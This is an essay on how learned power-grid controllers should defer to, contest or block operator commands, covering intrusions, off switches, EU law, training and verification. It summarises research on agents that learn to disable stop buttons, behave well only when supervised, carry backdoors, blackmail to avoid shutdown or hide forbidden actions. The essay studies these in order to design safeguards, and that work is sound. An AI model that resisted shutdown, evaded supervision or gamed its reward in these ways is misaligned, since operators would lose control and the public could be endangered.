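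A simple interlock is attractive because engineers can test it completely. If it has ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. Nobody can do that for a neural network that reads the loadings of 186 lines. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a group of equipment suppliers convened by the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes how engineers took the same approach in systems where a failure would be disastrous, wrapping complex digital devices in a small logic device that they could test fully. According to the briefing, some engineers think formal checking of software becomes impractical beyond 20,000 lines of code.

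The briefing nevertheless doesn't bar all learned software from blocking. In the most critical systems, it rules out autonomous action by generative AI, such as language models, and requires a person to make the final decision. It accepts that other machine learning can act in place of the operator there, and form part of a safety system, on the grounds that such software is deterministic.

Determinism is a weak reason for this much trust, because a system that always gives the same output for the same input can be wrong every time. In the briefing's fictional example, a machine learning forecast leads an operator to set a charging station's limit too high, and a feeder overloads. The briefing also says that these algorithms can keep adjusting as they run, so earlier tests may not apply to the current software. ISA's official position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, is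 more cautious, describing machine learning systems as largely black boxes with incomplete testing and no well-established way to assure their safety. These limitations are a good reason not to let learned software make final refusals for now.

### Six commands

Six commands show where the three positions disagree. The column for stated grounds reads the table of Slavkovik and colleagues literally.

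| Command | Operator has the last word | Stated grounds | Interlocks only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure but costly redispatch | Yield | Refuse, except in an emergency | Yield | Yield |
| Opening a line that breaks N-1 | Contest | Block | Contest | Contest, and escalate if there is time |
| Energising a line where a crew is working | Contest | Block | Block | Block |
| Emergency load shedding | Yield | Block | Yield | Yield |
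| Disconnecting many customers from a suspicious session | Yield to the account | Ask for authorisation | Depends on the login rules | Block until a second person confirms |
| Handing over or switching off the controller | Yield | Not covered | Yield | Yield |

**Costly redispatch.** In the three-line example, an operator cuts the transfer to 300 megawatts when 400 would be secure. At €100 per megawatt-hour, the extra cut costs €10,000 an hour. The controller should carry out the order immediately, then tell the operator that 100 megawatts could safely be restored. Because the operator can reverse redispatch, commenting afterwards can still avoid most of the extra cost, while objecting first would delay the part of the cut that the grid needs.

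**Breaking N-1.** An operator orders one of the three lines opened at 750 megawatts. The controller should contest the command but not block it, because the operator may know about a cracked insulator. A fixed interlock couldn't replace the controller here either, because it would have to estimate the grid's state and simulate every contingency, and so would no longer be simple. If the operator confirms the command without giving a reason and the work can wait, the controller should escalate.

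Before repair work starts on a power line, the operator gives the crew leader a permit, and the line stays dead until the leader reports that everyone is clear. Until then, the operator and crew leader effectively share authority over the line, so an operator who orders it energised is acting without the leader's agreement. The controller can therefore block the order and still be deferring to people. The check is simple enough for an interlock, which would prevent the breaker from closing while a permit is open.

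If a permit is out of date because the crew went home and forgot to report, the operator should call the crew leader, who can close it and so remove the reason for the block. An override button would be quicker, but a tired operator who was sure the crew had left could kill someone by pressing it.

A learned controller can still add checks beyond the interlock's. If no permit is open but the outage schedule lists work on the line that afternoon, the interlock would allow the command, but the controller should ask the operator to confirm by telephone that the line is clear. The controller should never be able to close a permit itself, so that it can't weaken the interlock's protection.

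After refusing a command, the controller can stop or look for another way to reach the operator's goal. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes simulated agents of both kinds. One version of a drone stops at a prohibited zone and waits for a new command, while the other plans a way around it. Neither kind violated its rules in the tests, although the second may reach its goal in a way the user didn't expect. On a grid, an unexpected route could send power towards another crew. A controller that finds a second line to supply the town should therefore propose it and wait.

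**Emergency load shedding** disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. It is sure to do harm, and the larger harm it is meant to prevent may never happen, so a controller can easily misjudge it. In RTE's 2021 competition, an agent failed if a single customer lost power, so any agent trained for it would score load shedding as one of the worst possible commands. Yet the task force on the 2003 blackout concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have averted the blackout. The cascade eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much.

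The controller should immediately carry out an order to disconnect load, because another line may trip within a minute. If a reliability coordinator issued the order, NERC's rules also require the company to comply. But an operator could type 2,000 megawatts instead of 200. If the controller calculates that 200 is enough, it can disconnect that amount immediately and ask the operator to confirm the other 1,800.

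### Ukraine, 2015: an operator's account without the operator

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. They had stolen staff passwords months earlier and used them to enter the control networks from outside. They opened breakers at about 30 substations through the operators' own control software. In one control room, the staff watched the cursor move by itself while their mouse no longer worked. The intruders also damaged the devices that carried remote commands to some substations, so crews had to drive out and close breakers by hand.

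A controller that always yielded to commands from an operator's account would have carried out all of these. The case for deferring to operators rests on their training, authority and knowledge of the situation, and an intruder with a stolen password has none of these. So the identity of whoever gave a command has to be established before the controller evaluates whether the command is wise.

N-1 checks do little to reveal an intruder. Disconnecting customers usually lowers the flow on the remaining lines, so the grid may pass the check while whole towns lose power. Better signs are a login from outside the building, two sessions under one name, or a rapid series of breaker openings that match no outage plan and relieve no overload. The last sign also helps distinguish an attack from emergency load shedding, which normally follows a visible problem on the grid, but it isn't conclusive because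 an intruder can wait for a storm or falsify the measurements.

Even a good intruder detector will mostly flag genuine operators. Suppose a company has 20,000 operator sessions a year, one of which belongs to an intruder. A detector that flags 99 per cent of intruders and 0.1 per cent of genuine sessions will flag about 20 genuine sessions and, almost certainly, the intruder's, so about one flagged session in 21 is hostile. Locking out every flagged operator would be dangerous, for example when a crew has moved to the backup control room after a fire and its logins look strange.

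A narrower response would block only commands that disconnect many customers, and only until a second person in the control room confirms them at another console. Two people sitting side by side can do so in perhaps ten seconds. If the frequency fell too far in the meantime, automatic relays would still disconnect customers. The learned part should only raise the suspicion, and a fixed rule should impose the block, so that the block still works if the intruder has tampered with the controller.

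Refusals also give an attacker something new to exploit. Mirsky warns that someone could use a machine's ability to disobey against its own safeguards, and proposes a second layer of protection around it. In Ukraine, the attack would have lasted longer if the intruders had also been able to make software reject the operators' attempts to reconnect customers. This is another reason to let the controller block only disconnections.

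### Orders about the controller itself

The first five commands change the grid. An operator can also give orders that change only the controller's role: cancel this action, leave this region alone, hand over, switch off. The controller should always yield to these orders. It may report what it was doing, but it should not contest them, and the operator should not have to give a reason.

A rule that the controller must always accept being switched off works better than one with an exception for when the harm would be too great, because a controller with a faulty model would also misjudge that harm, as in the off-switch games. Tampering strengthens the case for this rule. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe attackers who implant a backdoor in a model, which appears to function normally until a trigger activates the backdoor. The off switch should therefore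 cut the link between the controller and the equipment, and should work even if the controller does not respond.

Yielding also does relatively little harm, provided that the company has prepared for it. A wrong grid command can black out a city within seconds, whereas operators who wrongly switch off the controller can still run the grid with their other tools, as they did before they had it. If they could no longer do so, the company would already have a problem, because the controller can also crash. Operators need regular practice without the controller to maintain this ability.

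There are three serious objections to letting operators switch off the controller. An operator might do so in the middle of a switching sequence, or to get around a block. An intruder might switch it off before doing anything else. And people may be too slow to take over some of its work, such as the balancing within milliseconds that Sharma and Pursiainen consider suitable for full automation.

A good handover procedure deals with most of this. When an operator presses "hand over", the controller starts no new actions and brings any sequence in progress to a layout it has already tested. It lists the overrides in force, the actions it had planned and the next operating limit the grid is likely to reach. Conventional automation takes over anything too fast for people. The operator then accepts control, and the display keeps showing that the controller is off, in line with Jalaeian and colleagues'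 advice on mode changes. Otherwise a colleague who arrives an hour later may assume the controller is still checking commands.

A separate "stop now" button skips all these steps. It may leave the grid in an awkward layout, but an operator who sees the controller doing damage can't wait for an orderly handover. Either button should alert the shift supervisor, who can find out whether an operator or an intruder pressed it.

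The interlock for repair crews and the second-person rule for mass disconnections should run on separate equipment, so that an impatient operator or an intruder cannot bypass them by switching off the controller. Unlike switching off the controller, disabling an interlock removes protection from a person or a piece of equipment, so it needs its own procedure with at least two people.

### Whom to call, and what happens meanwhile

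A rule like "ask a supervisor" is too vague to program. The best person to call is whoever can resolve the particular doubt, and that may not be the most senior person. A senior operator in the same room sees the same screens and may share the same mistake. In 2006, the people who knew the relay setting on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line worked for the neighbouring company. A reliability coordinator can see problems that cross company borders, and only the crew leader knows whether everyone has left the line.

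The time available limits how many people the controller can involve. Suppose a line is overloaded and the operator has five minutes left to choose redispatch, but instead orders a switching action that the controller expects to make the overload worse. The operator takes 30 seconds to read and answer the controller's objection. Reaching the senior operator, explaining the dispute and getting a decision might take another two and a half minutes, which leaves two minutes. Calling the reliability coordinator next would take just as long and finish 30 seconds too late. If the controller needs both people, it has to alert them at the same time.

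The company also has to decide beforehand what happens to the command while everyone waits, and what happens if nobody answers. The times below are illustrations:

| Command in dispute | Whom to call | While waiting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a line for planned work | Senior operator, or the neighbouring company if the overload would fall on its grid | Hold for up to ten minutes | The operator's decision stands |
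| A doubtful remedy for an existing overload | Senior operator | Hold only until the Last Time To Decide | The operator's decision stands |
| Energising a line with an open permit | Crew leader | Keep blocking | Keep blocking |
| Mass disconnection from a suspicious session | A second person in the control room | Keep blocking | Keep blocking and call the shift supervisor |

In the first two rows, the operator can end the hold at any time by giving a reason, such as the damaged insulator. Without this option, the controller would have an unintended veto whenever nobody answered the telephone. If someone does answer, the company's normal chain of command settles the matter, and the controller only supplies its calculation.

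The message to the supervisor should give both the operator's reason and the controller's, and the operator should see the message. Operators who suspect that software is reporting them in secret will probably stop telling it anything useful. The company should also test the channel regularly, because warnings can fail to get through, as when Karlsruhe's warning never reached the air traffic controller before the Überlingen mid-air collision.

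### Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a button or similar procedure. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, oversight measures can also include built-in limits that the system itself can't override. The Act therefore supports having the controller always yield to an order to switch off.

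The company might also breach its duty under the Act to let people override the system's output if a learned controller refused a command and the operator had no way to force it through. An interlock that follows rules written entirely by engineers probably doesn't count as an AI system under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. This gives companies another reason to use separate devices for any block that operators can't override.

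Whether Article 14 reaches a particular controller depends on what the controller is for. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, lists three conditions for a high-risk system in this field:

- The system must serve as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
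- It must help to manage or operate certain critical services, including electricity supply.
- The company using it must be a designated "critical entity" under another EU law.

A large transmission company could well meet the last two conditions, so the first is likely to decide most cases. The draft guidelines exclude software that only improves cost or efficiency, such as a demand forecast used where other equipment handles safety. They include software that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability or the distribution of load. A controller that only looks for cheaper redispatch is therefore probably outside Article 14, while one that checks operators' commands for dangerous overloads is probably inside, although the guidelines give no example that matches it exactly. This could perversely lead companies to leave out safety warnings to avoid the legal duties.

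Keeping a person in charge doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. The EU AI Act exempts software that only prepares material for a decision, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude any system that produces a specific recommendation. An advisory system that told an operator which line to switch wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

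These requirements do not apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their start for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore install a controller before December 2027 and stay outside Article 14 for years. But learned controllers need retraining as the grid changes, and retraining may eventually count as a significant design change.

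## How could a deference policy be trained?

Engineers can write parts of a deference policy as fixed rules, such as blocking any command to energise a line that has an open work permit. They use training for the parts that need judgement, especially deciding which commands are doubtful enough to contest. Companies have few recorded examples of such decisions to train on.

### What the logs leave out

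A control room log might record that an operator opened a line at 14:02, but rarely which other remedies the operator rejected, whether a colleague objected, or what someone said on the phone that settled the matter. Voice recordings may contain some of this, but NERC requires companies to keep them for only 90 days.

Serious conflicts are also rare. If 20 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, software that never objects is right 99.8 per cent of the time, and a training method that counts every error equally is unlikely to produce anything better.

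The outcome of a command is a misleading label too. E.ON Netz had opened the Conneforde–Diele line several times before the 2006 disturbance without causing a blackout, so software that learned from outcomes would have rated the command as safe. A company could instead rerun the N-1 check on the archived state of the grid for each past command. It should then ask the operators about any command that failed the check, preferably within a few days, while they still remember their reasons.

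### Imitating operators

Imitation learning adjusts a policy until it assigns a high probability to what people did in each recorded situation. To learn deference this way, a controller needs examples of one person responding to another's command, such as an operator who stops switching when a senior colleague says to.

A policy trained on operators' logs will copy their mistakes along with their skill. If operators skip the N-1 calculation before familiar switching, the controller learns that familiar switching needs no objection. It can also copy habits that have nothing to do with safety. If night crews are too short-staffed to check each other's work, the controller will learn to object less at night.

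Imitation is also unreliable in situations that the logs don't cover. One poor action can put the grid in a state that no operator has been in, where the policy has nothing to copy and may well do something worse. Imitation is a reasonable way to teach a controller normal practice before other training, but it is poorly suited to teaching the controller to recognize when normal practice is wrong.

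### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model together with a rule for passing cases to a person. In simple form, the loss for each case is

loss = (1 − *s*) × (model's error) + *s* × (person's error)

where *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides for itself. Training minimises the total over all cases. An older method, rejection learning, charges a fixed price for each case passed on, so the model passes on whatever it is unsure about. That can be a mistake. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting an unusual type of melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should keep those cases despite its doubts.

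Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all errors count equally, the best rule is to pass a case on when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. For example, if a controller's decision is 90 per cent likely to be right, it should pass the case to an operator who is right in 95 per cent of such cases, but not to one who is right in 80 per cent. A company can also add a penalty for using the operator's time. If that penalty is 8 per cent of the penalty for an error, the controller should keep the case even when the better operator is on shift.

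Mozannar and Sontag's method treats passing a case to a person as one more possible answer. Every example trains the model towards the correct answer, and an example that the person got right also trains it towards passing the case on. Learning both at once lets a simple model concentrate on the cases that people get wrong. However, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with the method's loss function and several of its successors, a model of limited complexity can fail to learn a perfect division of cases between itself and the person, even when it could represent one. Later versions of the method can choose among several experts, which would suit escalation.

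The main obstacle is data, because the method needs the right answer and a sample of the person's decisions for each case. Madras and colleagues had to simulate decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training when some of the experts' decisions are missing, which would help a power company with incomplete logs.

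Learning to defer also assumes that no one has decided the case yet, but when a controller doubts a command, the operator has already decided. That decision is evidence in favor of the action, since a trained person looked at the grid and chose it. A company would need to train the controller on commands, replace the option of passing a case on with the option of yielding to the operator, and assign a much larger loss to a missed overload than to a needless question.

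### How a controller can learn to avoid overrides

Reinforcement learning needs no record of correct answers. But if operators override the agent while it is learning, the overrides affect its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing when that happens, so it learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes is still the more valuable job. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated agent learns to make a detour to disable its stop button before returning to where it earns rewards.

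If operators often cancel large switching actions, a learned controller might split them into small ones that attract less attention. It could also learn to provoke overrides. If the controller is rewarded for the healthy grid that follows when an operator takes over and fixes an overload, it can increase its reward by causing problems that operators will fix.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a running estimate *Q* of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

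- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the action actually taken next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If an operator forces a poor action in the next situation, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, but Q-learning still uses the best action available. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with *γ* = 0.5, a route that gives a reward of 1 per step has a total value of 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, its value is no more than 1.75. Another route gives only 0.9 per step but never leads to an interruption, so its value is 1.8. Sarsa can settle on this route, while Q-learning still prefers the first. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action that its own policy would have chosen.

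Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested how different learners behave under supervision. Their agent could perform a task in a simulation or in reality, and could earn an extra point in either by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and forced it to abort if the policy exploited the flaw in that simulation.

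| Learner | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Choose reality, exploit the flaw openly and be stopped |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Behave properly when simulated, then exploit the flaw in reality |

Each learning algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which keep the policies that earn the most reward, produced the agent that earned the highest reward and was the most dangerous. Langlois and Everitt prefer agents that get caught, because the agents' behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

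A controller that ignored every change to its actions would perform worse in other ways. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the learners that left their off switch alone also drank simulated whisky, which made their later moves partly random. A controller of this type might never learn to work around a breaker that often fails to open. To avoid this, the training data should record an override as a changed action and a faulty breaker as part of the environment. The log therefore has to store both the action the controller chose and the one the equipment carried out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that the simpler option of deleting every interrupted episode is also likely to bias the learning.

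The guarantee for Q-learning has conditions that a live grid can't meet. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. Interruptions must also sometimes fail to take effect during learning, although the chance of failure shrinks towards zero. No control room should accept a stop button that is designed to fail sometimes. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. This matters because one such method, PPO, has done well in RTE's grid competitions, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025).

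A company can avoid most of the problem by training the policy in a simulator and keeping it fixed while it is in use. Overrides during a shift then can't change the controller's behaviour until engineers have reviewed them. The engineers should still use the operators' reasons for overriding, or the controller will propose the same bad action again.

### Practising with simulated operators

A simulator can produce thousands of conflicts in a night, but it needs operators who give commands. Engineers can program simulated operators with a chosen error rate and give them information the controller lacks. Madras and colleagues similarly simulated three types of decision-maker: an accurate one with extra information, a biased one, and an inconsistent one.

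A controller can learn the wrong policy if simulated operators make mistakes at a different rate from real ones. Suppose real operators make a mistake in 0.2 per cent of commands, but engineers set the simulated rate at 2 per cent to get more examples. A weak warning sign, such as a heavily loaded line nearby, accompanies half of the bad commands and a tenth of the sound ones. Under the earlier cost model, the controller should yield when the probability of harm is below 0.5 per cent, contest the command between 0.5 and 7.3 per cent, and block it above that. When the warning sign appears, the real probability is about 1 per cent, so the controller should contest the command. A controller trained on the simulated rate would put the probability at about 9 per cent and block it.

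| | Probability of harm learned in training | Response learned | True probability on shift | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 1.1% | Contest | 0.11% | Yield |
| Warning sign | 9.3% | Block | 1.0% | Contest |

On shift, this controller would block about 1,000 of every 10,000 commands and contest all the others. Only ten of the blocked commands would be bad. Training with operators who make too few mistakes causes the opposite fault. If they made mistakes in only 0.02 per cent of commands, the controller would learn to yield even when it detected the warning sign.

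Engineers can speed up training by having simulated operators make more mistakes than real ones do, as long as they afterwards correct the probabilities to match real error rates. The simulated mistakes should also resemble those people make, because random slips are easier to detect than mistakes that look sensible at the time, such as the one at Three Mile Island. Some simulated operators should act on information the controller doesn't have, such as a telephone report of a cracked insulator. Otherwise the controller will learn that every command that breaks N-1 is a mistake.

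### A reward table for opening a line

Suppose an operator orders a line opened, and the controller can either carry out the order at once or contest it. A bad order is one that breaks N-1 without a good reason. The reward has four terms, all of them penalties, with invented values:

- **Harm:** 100 points, on average, if a bad order goes ahead.
- **Delay:** 1 point for each objection.
- **False objection:** 4 more points if the order was sound.
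- **Missed objection:** 20 points for carrying out a bad order without objecting, even if nothing goes wrong.

If an objection leads the operator to correct 80 per cent of bad orders, the average rewards are:

| | Sound order | Bad order |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out at once | 0 | −120 |
| Contest | −5 | −21 |

The controller does better by contesting an order when the probability that the order is bad exceeds 5/104, or about 4.8 per cent. If 900 of 1,000 orders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, 90 each have a 2 per cent chance, and 10 each have a 50 per cent chance, then on average 7.7 of the 1,000 are bad.

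| Penalties | Contest above | Objections | Bad orders contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 4.8% | 10 | 5.0 |
| False objection raised from 4 to 400 | 80.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Missed objection raised from 20 to 10,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 7.7 |

The controller would never object if an engineer chose the 400 to avoid annoying operators, and it would object to everything if the engineer chose the 10,000 to avoid ever missing a needed objection. The last row contests the most bad orders, but this helps only if operators go on reading objections of which more than 99 per cent are false. The simulated operator should therefore have an attention budget, so that needless objections make later ones less effective.

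Training can fail if the agent is penalised for harm but not for missed objections, because most orders that break N-1 do no damage, as the next failure doesn't come. Suppose one bad order in 10,000 causes a blackout, which carries a penalty of a million points. The average harm is 100 points per bad order, but an agent that practises on 5,000 bad orders has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing a blackout. It would then learn that objecting only loses points. The 20-point penalty applies to every missed objection, so the agent can learn without seeing a blackout. Engineers could also penalise each bad order by its average harm, calculated from the N-1 result and an estimated failure rate.

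The follower's reward in Hornig and Mirsky's game does not depend on how severe the harm is. For a single command, an unsure follower would therefore do best to refuse only when the chance of harm exceeded one in three, which is far too high for a command that could black out a city. Using only penalties, as in the line-opening example, avoids the incentive behind safety traps.

### Learning which commands to question

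Checking every command can be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a machine that learns when to consider refusing. At first it checks whether randomly chosen commands are feasible, safe, acceptable under legal and social norms, and efficient. It then looks for patterns in the contexts, tasks and users that led to trouble, and concentrates its checks on those.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and a controller checks 5 per cent of them all, it will find one dangerous command on average and has a 36 per cent chance of finding none. Software can run an N-1 check on every command anyway, so a power company should save sampling for checks that take people's time, such as asking an engineer to review an operator's reasons. A controller that learns patterns for individual operators might also learn to treat the most experienced person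 on shift as less reliable, because an operator who handles most of the emergencies will give more unusual commands than colleagues do.

### Written rules for language models

A company can give a language-model agent its operating rules in plain words. It can also fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. The difficulty is getting the model to apply the rules in situations the examples don't cover.

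The best evidence comes from research on general AI misconduct rather than control rooms. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested a model from the AI company Anthropic on fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved properly reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful reasoning about why the behaviour was right, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

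Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better in the audits.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less encouraging. OpenAI trained a model on 230,000 documents that described AI systems choosing the right action and gave their reasons. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but on tests where it had to carry out tasks, it did no better than a model that hadn't been trained on them. Including reasons in the training data is therefore not always enough. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the two experiments aren't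 directly comparable.

Training that corrects a fault can also work on new tests and larger models when researchers can measure the fault precisely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten such faults, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for deference, because a sycophantic controller might withdraw a correct objection when the operator sounds annoyed. But the agents had public benchmarks, and a power company would first have to build a benchmark for operators' commands.

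A good training example for a control room would give the reason as well as the response. It might explain that the controller blocks an order to energise a line under repair because the crew leader shares authority over it. A model that had learned the reason might then question an order to energise a line where a crane was working nearby without a permit. Engineers could check this by leaving all crane cases out of the training data and then testing the model on them. They should still use an interlock to enforce the block, because even extensively trained models can break rules. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

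### What researchers have tried on grids

Researchers have often tested reinforcement learning on simulated grids, mostly to teach switching. De Mol and colleagues trained regional agents to propose actions and a coordinating agent to choose among them, on grids with 5 and 14 substations. Their reward increases as line flows fall further below their limits. Neither that reward nor the overload penalty that Fuxjäger and colleagues used includes a term for an operator's commands. RTE's competitions came closer to training deference, because their agents also had to decide when to warn a person.

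Mozannar and Sontag tested learning to defer on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. The experiments on interruption used toy worlds with only a few situations. Hornig and Mirsky present their game as a testbed for training but report no trained agents. Picault and Goubet showed that language-model agents can run N-1 studies on grid models, but this tests whether the agents can use the tools, not whether they object at the right time.

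In the grid agent that Fuxjäger and colleagues built, operators can use a setting between 0 and 1 to control how strongly the agent favors switching over redispatch. At 0.5, the agent needed about a fifth as much redispatch as a plan without switching, and a little over half as many switching operations as a plan without redispatch. It also left less congestion than either plan. An operator who dislikes frequent switching can lower the setting instead of repeatedly rejecting the same kind of advice.

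## How could a deference policy be verified?

Good scores in training are weak evidence for a deference policy, because the same simulated operators who shaped the policy also produced the scores. Before a company connects a learned controller to its breakers, it needs evidence for three claims:

| Claim | What counts as a failure | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller yields when it should | It contests or blocks a sound command | Records from ordinary shifts |
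| It objects when it should | It carries out a dangerous command without objecting | Simulated conflicts and drills |
| It never obstructs a handover | Its commands still reach the equipment after the operator presses "stop now" | Inspection of the switch, then drills |

The company has to test whether the controller objects when it should, yields to the operator, and never obstructs a handover. It has to run all three tests on the same version of the software, because a controller that never objected would still pass the last two.

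The handover claim is the easiest to prove if the off switch physically cuts the link between controller and equipment, because engineers then only have to check the switch. The slower "hand over" button lets the controller finish a switching sequence, so it needs a time limit, after which the switch cuts the link anyway. Even then, a controller could hinder a handover in ways that only a drill would reveal, such as leaving the grid in an awkward layout or filling the screen with messages.

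### Rules that a shield can enforce

A shield is a separate component that stops actions breaking a stated safety rule before they reach the equipment. The interlock that protects repair crews is a very simple shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering: they step in only when the system would otherwise be certain to break the rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a similar design with three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

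With either design, engineers can verify the simpler parts around the neural network without examining the network itself, but they have to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this requirement the main downside of the method. Grid companies have an advantage here because they already have power-flow simulators.

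Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. It simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit. Malik forced a line out of service and let each controller run for up to 200 steps, with these averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
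|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain policy's survival, but lines still became overloaded because a veto can't remove an overload that an outage has already caused. On a larger grid, the plain policy survived every run without a shield. The paper is only modest evidence that shields help, because there were so few runs and it is unclear about what replaces a vetoed action.

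Malik's rule also omits contingencies, and a shield can guarantee only the rule that engineers gave it. In the three-line example, opening one line at 750 megawatts loads the other two to 94 per cent. This shield would allow that, although the next failure would black out the city.

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, did put a contingency into the rule, the loss of every outside connection for a set time. Their learned controller runs a microgrid, a small local grid with its own solar or wind power and batteries. The safety layer works backwards from the end of the outage to find how much charge the batteries need now. Suppose a neighbourhood draws 3 megawatts from its battery and must be able to run alone for two hours. Ignoring losses, it needs 3 megawatt-hours with one hour left and 6 at the start, so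 the layer would cut back any sale of power that left less than 6 megawatt-hours in the battery.

The layer's model can be simpler than the real grid as long as it allows for everything the real grid might do. Eichelbeck and colleagues modelled only real power and ignored line losses, so their guarantee does not cover voltage. Their layer also replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. That works for the controller's proposals, but it would be a bad way to treat an operator's command, because the operator would believe the original had gone through.

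### When the controller keeps trying

A controller whose proposal fails a check will often try another. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated attempts can defeat a check that looks reliable. If a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad actions and the controller submits ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 per cent. After 50 attempts, it is 92 per cent. These figures assume that the check's errors are independent, but they apply even if the controller isn't looking for a loophole.

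Wan and colleagues address this by having the shield compute the whole set of permitted actions from its own measurements, and having engineers count any set with even one bad action as a failure. If the controller cannot bypass the shield and the fallback is sound, the resulting bound on risk holds for any controller, including a new version installed mid-shift. The risks add up over time. At one in a million per decision, 10,000 decisions a year carry a risk of up to 1 per cent, plus any risk that remains in the fallback.

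### Why "this objection was warranted" resists proof

Suppose the telemetry is identical whether or not a crew has just phoned the operator about a cracked insulator. If the crew has called, the controller should open the line at once. If not, it should object because opening the line breaks N-1. A check that uses only telemetry can't be right in both situations. Wan and colleagues proved a general version of this:

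*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the risk that the check permits something unsafe, *β* is the chance that it fails to give a useful answer, and *δ* measures how different the two situations look in the data, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If they look identical and the company accepts a 5 per cent risk of permitting something unsafe, the check will fail to give a useful answer at least 95 per cent of the time. More computing power can't improve this, but if more information raised *δ* to 0.9, *α* and *β* could both be as low as 5 per cent. This is a strong argument for contesting a doubtful command instead of blocking it, because the operator's answer can supply the missing information.

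*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns AI agents that change cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes shields, which can enforce formal limits on a system's state, from checks for mistakes of meaning, which remain probabilistic. In a control room, a controller's objection may be right about an overload and still be unwarranted because the operator had already planned for it.

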